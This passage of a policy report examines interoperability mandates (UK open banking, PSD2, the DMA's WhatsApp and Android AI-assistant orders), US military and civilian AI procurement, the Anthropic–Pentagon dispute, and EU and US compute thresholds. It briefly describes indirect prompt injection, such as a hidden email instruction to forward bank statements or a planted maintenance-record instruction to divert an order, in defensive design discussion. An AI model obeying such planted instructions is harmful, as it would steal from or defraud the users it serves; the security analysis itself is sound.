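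The work took far longer than planned. Five of the nine banks missed the first deadline for sharing account data, in January 2018. The CMA then agreed a longer list of improvements with the banks. Only six banks had completed it by January 2023, and the last finished in 2024.

Use grew slowly at first, reaching about 1 million people in January 2020 and 7 million in January 2023. Open Banking Limited, as the implementation body is now known, announced in July 2025 that the total had passed 15 million. It counted 31 million payments in March 2025, about 70% more than a year earlier but still far fewer than the roughly two billion debit card payments people in the UK make each month. But customers chose to make those open banking payments, so the system has clearly achieved the voluntary use that GOSIP never did, when agencies bought OSI products but kept using TCP/IP.

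### The EU's rule without a common interface

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect in January 2018 and gave authorised firms a similar right of access to payment accounts. It covered every bank that offered online payment accounts, not just the largest nine. Detailed security rules followed in September 2019. They let each bank build a dedicated interface or adapt the one its customers already used, and did not prescribe a common set of commands.

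Industry groups tried to supply a common specification. Many banks adopted one from the Berlin Group, a European association of banks and payment firms, while French banks largely used one called STET and Polish banks wrote their own. Even banks that followed the same specification could choose different options, the same problem OSI had posed for GOSIP. A budgeting app covering the whole EU therefore had to build and maintain many connections, or pay an intermediary that had already built them. When the Commission proposed to revise the rules in 2023, it chose not to impose a single interface, largely because banks and intermediaries had already spent so much on the existing ones.

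The comparison favours the British approach but does not isolate its effect. PSD2 applied in the UK as well, so the nine banks were under both sets of rules. Britain also had a few large banks with most of the customers, and a system for instant transfers that had been running since 2008. Much of the EU had neither. The EU has no single body that counts users as Open Banking Limited does, so it is hard to say how much further ahead Britain is. The clearest benefit of a common interface is that it saves work. If 50 apps each connect to nine banks with nine different interfaces, their developers must build 450 connections. With a common interface, developers need only one design per app, and each bank has to support only one.

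In both cases, the law let outside firms read a customer's account and start payments from it without breaking up the bank. The bank still held the customer's money, kept the ledger and decided whether to lend.

### WhatsApp and Article 7

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", a small group of very large platforms. Article 7 is meant to let users of rival messaging apps exchange messages with people on WhatsApp. Without this, a person who leaves WhatsApp can normally no longer message the people who stay, so a rival with a better app can still fail to attract users.

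The European Commission's *Messaging Interoperability* explains that a gatekeeper must publish an offer with its technical specifications and terms, then meet any reasonable request to connect within three months, free of charge. The duty covers only basic functions and takes effect in stages. WhatsApp had to support text messages and files between two people by March 2024, and group chats by September 2025. It has until September 2027 to add voice and video calls. Meta, which owns WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, is the only company under this duty so far.

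Meta chose to build the connection around WhatsApp's existing system. In the design its engineers described in 2024, the other company's app encrypts each message on the sender's phone and sends it in WhatsApp's format to WhatsApp's servers, which deliver it. Outside apps must match WhatsApp's level of end-to-end encryption, so that only the sender and recipient can read a message. Their developers must adapt to WhatsApp's own system, whereas a separate body wrote the standard that the British banks had to meet.

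Few have done so. European Commission staff wrote in April 2026 that two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, had launched services connected to WhatsApp in November 2025. Meta's March compliance report (2026), however, listed Haiket as still in advanced testing. BirdyChat, a Latvian app for professional users, opened to everyone in Europe in May 2026. WhatsApp began offering group chats across apps that December, 15 months after its deadline. Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2026) names only BirdyChat, since renamed Balsio, as ready to use them.

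The best indication of interest is BirdyChat's waiting list, which had 50,000 names when the app opened, according to PPC Land's *BirdyChat opens to 50k waitlist with WhatsApp interoperability in Europe* (2026). A messaging service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to become a gatekeeper, so even if everyone on the list joined and used the connection, there would be at most one of them for every 900 WhatsApp users.

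Meta's choices explain part of this. WhatsApp users have to switch on third-party chats before anyone on another app can reach them, and the feature works only in Europe, so a BirdyChat user can't count on reaching all of her contacts. *Opening up WhatsApp like this achieves nothing*, a review published by the Swiss retailer Digitec, reports that its reviewer still could not delete WhatsApp and ended up with five messaging apps on one phone. It also reports that the privacy-focused services Signal and Threema don't want to connect, because they fear that it would expose their users' identities and bring more spam. Both were among the most likely candidates, but the law helps competitors only on request, so it can't do much for them.

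Commission staff consider it too soon to judge Article 7, but expect the connection to become more attractive once it includes calls. They also record a case that suggests how much ease of use matters. The DMA requires Apple to let iPhone users install rival app stores, and one developer reported that 65% of the people who tried to install its store gave up. After Apple simplified the installation steps in July 2025, this fell to 25%.

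### The order to open Android

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires makers of the dominant operating systems to give outside developers the same access to a device's features as their own services have. Without that access, an AI assistant can answer questions, but it cannot respond to a spoken command while the screen is off, see what is in other apps, or operate them. On Android, Google largely reserved those abilities for its own assistant, Gemini.

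About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. The European Commission opened proceedings on AI interoperability on Android in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted the final ones on 16 July. The decision is binding, but proceedings of this type clarify a duty and cannot themselves lead to a fine, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google failed to comply, the Commission could open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

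The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* groups the 11 features under four headings:

| What the assistant needs | Examples of what Google must open |
|---|---|
| To be called | A spoken wake word; a long press on the home button |
| To know the context | Data that apps store on the phone; the screen, microphone and camera |
| To act | Sending messages or making appointments in other apps; operating an app's screen in the background |
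| To run | Google's small on-device models; the right to install a rival's models; background processing |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. It must give rivals any new function of these features as soon as its own services get it. Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027, but Google has a further year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

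Google may restrict five of the most sensitive features, including screen operation and centralised access to app data, to assistants that meet published privacy and security standards. Google or an independent certifier must assess each applicant within four weeks.

This was a concession. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that compares the draft with the final text, points out that the restricted features are the ones a rival assistant most needs to compete with Gemini. In an earlier decision about Apple's devices, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who could benefit. Now Google writes the certification criteria and approves the outside certifiers. It can also suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users.

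The final text also moved from design rules towards outcome rules. For wake words, the draft required Google to create an API or open an existing one. The final decision requires only that rivals be able to register a wake word, and leaves the method to Google. Wolters Kluwer argues that this makes the duty harder to enforce, because any developer can test a published API and report that it does not work, while checking a general promise of equal ability requires a Commission investigation. Most of Google's progress reports will also stay confidential unless the Commission asks for a public version. However, an order that names particular APIs could soon be out of date, because assistants change quickly.

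### Google's objections

Google has appealed. Two of its Android security managers, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), make its fullest technical case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. Their general worry is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. A chatbot confined to its own app can do limited damage if it obeys, but an assistant that can read and operate other apps could carry out the whole theft.

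They also make three specific complaints. The first is that microphone, camera and screen data are outside the certification scheme, so Google would have to offer any app continuous access to them. The second is that users could bypass certification and let an uncertified app do things such as operate the screen, which a scammer might talk them into. The third is that independent certifiers could approve an assistant without Google's involvement.

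The complaint about certifiers is the weakest, since Google approves them and can revoke a certification or suspend an assistant. On microphones and cameras, the Commission replies that rivals will face the same requirements for user consent and awareness as Google. This is fair to competitors but doesn't fully answer the security concern, because Google knows how its own assistant behaves and can't know this about every app. A consent screen also gives little protection to someone following a scammer's instructions over the phone, and the user bypass has the same problem.

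Google has a commercial interest in these arguments. Twelve outside security specialists signed the post in support of closer consultation, but several work for companies that sell testing and certification. Gemini, which already has this kind of access, also reads emails and web pages that an attacker could have written. Prompt injection is therefore a reason to limit what any assistant can do on a phone, including Google's, but it does not by itself justify leaving Google as the only company whose assistant has this access.

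*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the draft measures well targeted because they covered the points of access an assistant needs to work properly on Android. Google asked the EU's General Court in September 2026 to annul the decision. According to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), public reports suggest that Google has sought a temporary suspension only of a parallel order to share search data. If so, the Android deadlines will stand while the case continues.

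Apple responded to the same duty by deciding not to offer its new Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). Apple says that regulators rejected every solution it proposed, including the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which rival assistants would have reached the phone's features. The Commission says that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead. Whichever account is right, a company that would rather not share an interface can decline to launch the feature that depends on it. A government that required distributed AI designs would have to expect some developers to do the same, and would need a market large enough to make withholding products costly.

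The Commission has also used ordinary competition law to open an interface to AI. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for the system businesses use to reach customers on WhatsApp, which ended access for other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. The Commission ordered Meta to restore the earlier free access within five working days while it investigates, according to European Interest's *Commission implements interim measures to ensure free access to WhatsApp*. This was much faster than the Android process, but Meta only had to restore a connection that already existed.

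### A phone that must admit rival assistants

Suppose the Android decision survives the appeal and Google carries it out in full. In late 2027, a user says a rival assistant's wake word and asks the assistant to order her usual groceries and text her flatmate the delivery time. The assistant finds the shopping list in the phone's stored data, opens the supermarket's app in a background window, fills the basket and pays. It then sends the text through the messaging app. A year earlier, only Gemini could have done all of this on her phone.

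Control is now more widely spread, because Google runs the operating system, another company runs the assistant, and the supermarket runs its own app. But under the earlier definition of a distributed design, this is the model with tools, in which one strong model plans and calls on outside services to carry out the steps. The user has swapped one such model for another, and the decision does not require Google or its rival to shrink or divide its model.

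The two measures proposed earlier lead to the same conclusion. If Gemini handled every request before the change, the concentration of control H was 1.0. If it later handles 60% and two rivals take 30% and 10% (invented shares), H falls to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The network gain hardly changes, because the three assistants do not work together. If the best of them can complete 80% of errands alone, having all three on the phone adds only the few errands that the best one fails and another can complete. A regulator that looked only at market shares would see a big step towards distribution, even though no assistant had become more capable.

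The decision does separate some of the parts around the model. Wake-word detection, screen operation and Google's on-device models become components that other companies can use, and a small developer no longer needs its own phone or operating system to reach users. From 2028, when several assistants can listen at once, a user could have one handle her messages and another her shopping. That would bring the phone closer to the market of separate services described by Drexler and by Tomašev and colleagues. It would depend on users choosing specialized assistants over a single one that does everything, and the certification rules may discourage specialization. Wolters Kluwer quotes a condition that a qualified assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on the user's intentions autonomously, so a simple agent that only books taxis might have to apply by another route.

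Rules that require equal access can also conflict with rules that limit access. The narrow design rule suggested earlier would forbid any single agent from both reading private data and sending messages outside. The Android decision requires Google to let rival assistants do both, because Gemini can. The two rules could coexist if the limit applied to every assistant, including Gemini, since the DMA entitles rivals only to what Google's own services get. Europe would then need a separate safety rule on permissions, because the DMA is meant to keep markets fair and open to competitors, and a market can be both even if assistants have too much access to users' phones.

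## How the US military buys modular systems and AI

Regulators had to order banks and phone makers to open their systems. A large customer can instead require an open design in its contracts. US law already requires the Defense Department's major weapon programmes to use a modular open systems approach "to the maximum extent practicable" (10 U.S.C. § 4401). This is the closest legal precedent for requiring AI systems to come in separate, replaceable parts. Congress first imposed the requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017, for major programmes that entered development after 1 January 2019, and later extended it to other acquisition programmes.

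### Modules, interfaces and data rights

In a modular design, each component has its own job, and engineers can change one component without redesigning the rest. An aircraft's engines and optical sensors, for example, could be separate modules. The connections between modules are called interfaces. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that an interface standard can specify physical, power and data connections. An open interface follows a widely supported standard, like the one that lets different manufacturers' appliances plug into the same American wall socket.

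A weapon can have thousands of interfaces, and opening all of them would be costly and impractical. GAO says programmes should open the ones next to parts likely to change or fail, and the ones that other systems need to connect to.

Suppose the Army wants a new camera for a helicopter it bought ten years ago. If the camera connects through an open standard, several firms can offer a replacement. If the original manufacturer designed the connection and kept the details secret, the Army may have to go back to that manufacturer and pay what it asks. The Army can avoid this by acquiring data rights, which here means permission to use the details of the connection and share them with competing firms. It doesn't need rights to the camera's internal design. An AI supplier could similarly disclose the format of the messages its agent accepts without disclosing the model's weights.

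The potential savings are large, because operating and maintaining a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost. But modular designs need more planning and investment at the start, and published interfaces may help an adversary find weaknesses. Converting an existing weapon is especially expensive, since the programme has to redesign it and buy the missing data rights.

A modular weapon can still contain a monolithic AI system, because the law makes parts easier to replace but doesn't limit what any part can do. A single powerful model in a replaceable module could fly a drone, choose its route and interpret all its camera footage. The department could replace that model with a competitor's, but nearly all the capability would still be in one model.

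### What the auditors found

Department policy has encouraged open systems in weapon electronics for 30 years, with inconsistent results. For the 2025 review, GAO examined 20 programmes that started after Congress made the approach mandatory. Nine were major programmes and 11 used a faster process meant to deliver within five years. Fourteen of the 20 reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent. Others cited the extra cost and design time. The self-reported figure of 14 doesn't show how many weapons now have competing suppliers for their parts.

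None of the 20 programmes had formally analysed the costs and benefits of a modular design, because the department's policy did not explicitly require it. Programme officials tend to focus on buying a weapon quickly and cheaply, while most of the savings from modularity come years later. Most programmes had also left some key elements of modular planning out of their documents.

GAO made 14 recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. By late 2026 it had carried out three, each by issuing guidance, and the other 11 remained open. The Air Force expected to finish its main updates by March 2027, and the Navy had no dedicated service-wide funding for the work.

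In June 2026 a department representative told GAO that it was not developing a method for estimating the costs of modular designs. The department also planned to stop setting modular requirements in policy. Instead, its leaders would tell programmes that they expected all of them to use the approach, and specialists would work out the details. The law still requires modular design "to the maximum extent practicable", and the department says it is making it a core element of its contract solicitations. That could influence companies more than a policy document does, because they must respond to a solicitation to win the work. But the legal standard is vague, and without a written policy or a way to compare costs and benefits, auditors will find it hard to show that a programme should have done more.

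### Memorandum 11 and its October deadline

For AI, the government's main concern has been dependence on a single supplier. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. In it he accused earlier administrations of creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The memorandum contains three orders that affect suppliers:

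- Within 120 days, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies had to update their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors.
- They had to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company could disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
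- They had to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. The memorandum did not require the new procedures to be public, and the department does not appear to have published any for buying from multiple vendors. The closest document is a set of contract templates dated 20 October, first reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), but these implement a different order, on political bias in AI. They give contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that their broad wording could deter smaller suppliers, which would work against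 the aim of having more vendors.

The department had begun using more suppliers before the deadline. Until recently, Anthropic was the only AI vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Pentagon then signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading company can change from month to month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, preferred ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both.

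### Several vendors, but one model for each job

Buying from several vendors does not by itself produce a distributed design. Suppose an intelligence analyst can choose among three models to summarize the previous night's ship movements. The model she picks searches the reports, looks for unusual patterns and writes the summary. She may pick another the next night, but that model will also do the whole job.

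If three vendors each handle a third of the department's work, the concentration measure H for the department is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33, compared with 1.0 when it had one vendor. H for the ship report is still 1.0, because one model under one operator does everything. The safety argument for distributed designs is mostly about how a system divides control within a job.

Having several vendors makes the department more resilient. If one model develops a fault or one company withdraws, staff can switch to another, and they can also compare the models' answers. In his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, describes using several rivals as a hedge that keeps any one of them from becoming a choke point. Having several vendors could also make a distributed system easier to assemble later, since the department would already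 have contracts with several developers.

The department's computer systems may not be ready for that. In September an official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, offered no API access and no way for the official to build agents. Its task force was teaching sailors to build agents in July, however, so access may vary. The same official, who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with Claude could accomplish what took four hours on government systems.

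The order against disabling is a bigger obstacle to distributed control. In the market of agents described earlier, each company can stop its own agent. Memorandum 11 is meant to take that power away from companies that supply the military. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company could keep a shutdown switch with the government's approval, or whether approval matters only for modifications. Nguyen takes the first view, but either way the government has the final say. A military system could still divide control among government offices, with a different office holding the switch for each agent. Those offices would all report to the president, though, so this would protect against mistakes and local abuses more than against a bad presidential order.

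### The dispute with Anthropic

The order against disabling followed a dispute over who could set limits on a military AI system. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began moving its work to other companies. Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

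Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

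The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Many safety advocates would consider some of that influence a safeguard, since a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may need to restrict or stop its model. The government's concern is also reasonable, because a private company that could switch off a system during an operation could endanger soldiers' lives and would be making decisions that normally belong to elected officials. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits, because the memorandum does not settle who has the authority to do so.

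The dispute shows the power of a large buyer and its limits. The department moved most of its own classified work away from Anthropic within months, including work that ran through Palantir. But Anthropic went to court rather than accept the department's terms, and the government still wanted some of its technology. Breaking Defense reported in June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for which the memorandum allows a waiver. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in his half of the assessment how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

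The military may not use its purchasing power as safety advocates would like. The military and safety advocates might both support open interfaces, independent tests and a choice of suppliers. But the military wants systems that follow its orders and stay available, so it may see a limit on an agent's abilities, or an off switch that someone else controls, as a defect.

### Civilian rules against lock-in

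Civilian agencies have more detailed public rules for avoiding dependence on one AI supplier. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, requires AI contracts to include protections against vendor lock-in. These can include data and models in portable formats, rights to code written under the contract, transparent prices, and help with moving to a new supplier. The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025. They exclude intelligence agencies and national security systems.

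Agencies can also favour vendors that offer well-defined APIs and don't require minimum spending. When agencies run their own tests, they must use data they have defined themselves and should keep it from the vendor. An agency could use the same method to test whether each part of a distributed system stays below a capability ceiling. But Vought strongly encourages agencies to specify the performance they need, which in practice means outcome rules. An agency that wanted a distributed design would have to explain why it was specifying the design as well as the performance.

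The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages contracts that many agencies share, has been writing a standard clause for AI. Its March 2026 draft called for open data formats and APIs (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*). The draft would also have let the government use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose (Gibson Dunn, *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements*, 2026). It barred models from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) found that the June version narrowed the government's licence but kept the ban on refusals and the portability terms.

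The ban on refusals could cause problems for a distributed design. If a supplier built an agent that handled only travel bookings and declined everything else, an agency might argue that the limit was one of the supplier's discretionary policies. The simplest solution would be for the agency to write the limit into the contract.

Other terms in the June draft would have made using many suppliers more expensive. The main contractor would have had to pass on obligations to model developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and give 30 days' notice before replacing any model. If each supplier replaced its model four times a year, a system with four suppliers would need 16 notices a year, compared with four for a system with one supplier.

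GSA's revised clause took effect on 19 October. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that contractors now need to extend their obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data. This gives contractors a small reason to limit what each agent can see. In the financial-report example, a search agent that reads only public news might be exempt, as long as its instructions contain no government information. The revised clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time. FedScoop doesn't mention the portability terms or the ban on refusals, so GSA may have changed or dropped them.

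### The government's share of the market

How much these contracts could influence AI design depends partly on the share of the developers' revenue that comes from the government. Nguyen calls the United States one of the largest customers for AI, but a very large customer can still account for a small share of revenue. No official figure exists for that share, so any estimate is rough.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so the full $200 million, if spent within the year, would have been about 1.5% of it. Civilian agencies and defence contractors also buy AI, but even if their purchases had tripled the total to $600 million, the share would have been about 4.6%. These buyers together therefore plausibly provide a low single-digit percentage of a leading developer's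 revenue. The share could be lower now, since AI revenue has grown quickly.

The government is a much more important customer for companies that specialise in defence, and it is effectively the only domestic buyer of AI for classified networks. It could probably persuade those suppliers to build distributed systems. It would be too small a customer to persuade a developer that earns about 95% of its revenue elsewhere, as it was with Ada and the Orange Book's highest class.

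### A clause that would favour a distributed design

Suppose an Army depot wants AI to order spare parts for helicopters. The system has to read maintenance records, work out which parts are needed, check stock and prices, and place orders. A contract could include the following terms, with invented figures:

1. The system shall have three agents. Only the reader may open maintenance records, only the checker may search stock and prices, and only the buyer may place orders.
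2. Separately owned companies shall supply the three agents, using models from different developers.
3. The whole system shall complete at least 85% of the depot's test jobs. No agent shall complete more than 40% on its own, even with every permission switched on.
4. Agents shall exchange messages only through a gateway that the depot runs and logs. The depot may share the message format with competing suppliers.
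5. The depot shall be able to stop any agent or the whole system, and its finance office shall be able to stop the buyer.
6. The depot shall send at least 90% of its routine orders through the system and account for the rest.

When a helicopter needs a new bearing, the reader sends the part number and quantity through the gateway, the checker finds a price, and the buyer places the order. Someone could hide an instruction in a maintenance record to send 500 bearings to another address. The reader might follow it, but the gateway can reject an order that large, and the buyer can ship only to the depot.

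The second and third terms rule out three copies of one strong model and guarantee a network gain of at least 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45. The fourth is based on data rights in weapon purchasing, and lets the depot replace one agent without replacing the others. The fifth keeps the switches within the government, as Memorandum 11 requires. The sixth addresses the problem that undermined the OSI requirement, which was that agencies could buy one system and use another.

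This design would probably cost more. Say a monolithic system would cost $10 million a year, including $1 million for running the model. If the three agents cost 2.64 times as much to run, as in the wealth-management test described earlier, the total would rise to $11.64 million. The depot would have to pay 16.4% more and would need a reason to think the added security was worth the money. The modular weapon programmes never weighed costs against benefits in this way.

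The 40% ceiling is the hardest term to keep because, as cheap general models improve, more of them will be able to do the whole job alone. Suppliers would then have to use older models or weaken newer ones, and some would decline to bid. Without the ceiling, the depot could still separate the permissions and use the gateway, and suppliers could meet those terms with models they already sell. But the design would not be distributed under the earlier definition, which limits each part's abilities.

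## How compute thresholds and outcome rules act on design

Unlike a purchase clause, which binds only the companies that want the contract, a law can bind every company that sells in a market. None of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires developers to prefer one architecture, but several attach duties to large training runs, which gives developers a reason to care how they divide a system's capability.

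### Models, systems and companies

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations, above which legal duties apply to a model. Two thresholds apply under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

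The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In October it was reviewing safety information from more than 30 companies, though its requests did not imply that any of them had broken the law (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

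A separate part of the Act regulates systems by use. A system that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, for example, is "high-risk". Amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed the duties for these and other listed uses to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed in place.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's thresholds closely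 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days California normally allows. The New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Rules | Trigger | What they regulate |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ operations for basic duties, 10²⁵ for systemic risk | Each model |
| EU, high-risk systems | A listed use, such as hiring | The whole system |
| California and New York | A model above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties reserved for developers with revenue above $500 million | The company, because of its models |

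### Ten specialists and one large model

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that can work in ten fields, including law, programming and medicine. It could train one model with 200 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. This gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the systemic-risk threshold.

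The company could instead train ten specialists, each with 67 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens each. Each specialist would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The total is still 4 × 10²⁵, but every specialist is 60% below the threshold, so the Act does not presume that any of them poses a systemic risk. Some might be exempt even from the basic duties. In an example from the guidelines, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

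The American laws have the same gap at a larger scale. California's SB 53 counts a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations as a frontier model, but not any of ten models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. It combines the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the main duties by setting up subsidiaries, but it does not combine the compute of separate models.

In the EU, splitting a model into specialists keeps a provider below the compute threshold only if it trains them separately from the start. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so ten fine-tuned versions of one base model count as one model. A provider that merges the weights of two models must count the compute used for both.

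Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is easier to exploit. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the larger model, which is usually much greater. A company could therefore train one very large model, keep it off the market and sell ten small ones that learned from it. New York's legislature anticipated this in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

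Companies can also divide the training among themselves. An outside company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another uses 2 × 10²⁴ more to improve it. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the threshold, but the first firm's model was below it and the second firm used only 22% of the original compute. Read literally, the rules require neither firm to assess the finished model for systemic risk. The one-third rule is only indicative, though, and the Commission says it will judge each case on its facts.

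### Who answers for the combination

The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Each of the ten specialists may fall short of that standard, even if the ten working together meet it.

The rules for high-risk systems handle combinations better. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, several AI systems with a combined purpose count as one, and companies cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting the architecture. Only genuinely separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work can stay outside the category. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* adds that the rule extends to connected agents and is meant to prevent evasion through system design. If one agent reads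 job applications, a second scores them and a third ranks the candidates, the employer is using one high-risk system.

A general-purpose combination could come under these rules too. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is normally high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This would probably cover the company with ten specialists if it marketed them as an assistant for everything. But the draft is not binding, and the high-risk duties focus on health, safety and fundamental rights. They do not require the company to assess whether the combination could, for instance, help someone build a weapon.

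Responsibility becomes less clear when ten firms each sell one specialist and the customer connects them. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act assigns. A customer that assembles a high-risk system for its own use can become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties, although it may know little about how each specialist works.

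Every specialist could also pass its own checks while the combination breaks the law. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves this with an example from lending. Each lending agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. To illustrate with invented numbers, two applicants each have an estimate of 70, and the pass mark is 60. The agent subtracts 4 for the applicant with a long credit history and approves the loan, but subtracts 12 for the one with a short history and refuses. The check on each agent tests whether people with the same adjusted score get the same decision, and the agent always passes. Yet if one ethnic group tends to have shorter histories, the bank will turn down more of that group's creditworthy members, which could break fair-lending law.

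This shows that regulators have to test the whole system as well as its parts. It does not count against distributed designs in particular, because a single model could discriminate in the same way. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work for the bank Santander, also cite a mathematical result about responsibility gaps, meaning outcomes for which no individual agent is responsible. Checking whether a sequence of collective decisions is free of such gaps is "Π₃-complete", which means computer scientists believe no fast general method can do it.

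The July amendments add a smaller complication. The Commission's AI Office is now the only supervisor when the same company or group develops both the model and the system built on it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A company that combines other firms' models will usually answer to national authorities, while the AI Office supervises the models. Some companies may therefore find it simpler to develop both the model and the system themselves.

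### Why few companies would split a model to avoid the rules

The guidelines also estimate compute from the number of chips, the hours they run and their speed. At half its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 4 × 10²⁵ operations take about 22.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the company would pay $45 million for either the single model or all ten specialists.

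Suppose, again with invented figures, that the systemic-risk duties cost $5 million and the basic duties $200,000 per model. Compliance then costs $5.2 million for the single model and $2 million for the ten specialists, so splitting saves $3.2 million, about 7% of the training bill. But each specialist has to learn language and general knowledge from scratch on a tenth of the compute. If Ngo is right about unified systems, the ten together will also perform worse than the single model. A company competing to have the best model would be very unlikely to accept that to save $3.2 million, though one whose model would end up just over the threshold might train a slightly smaller one.

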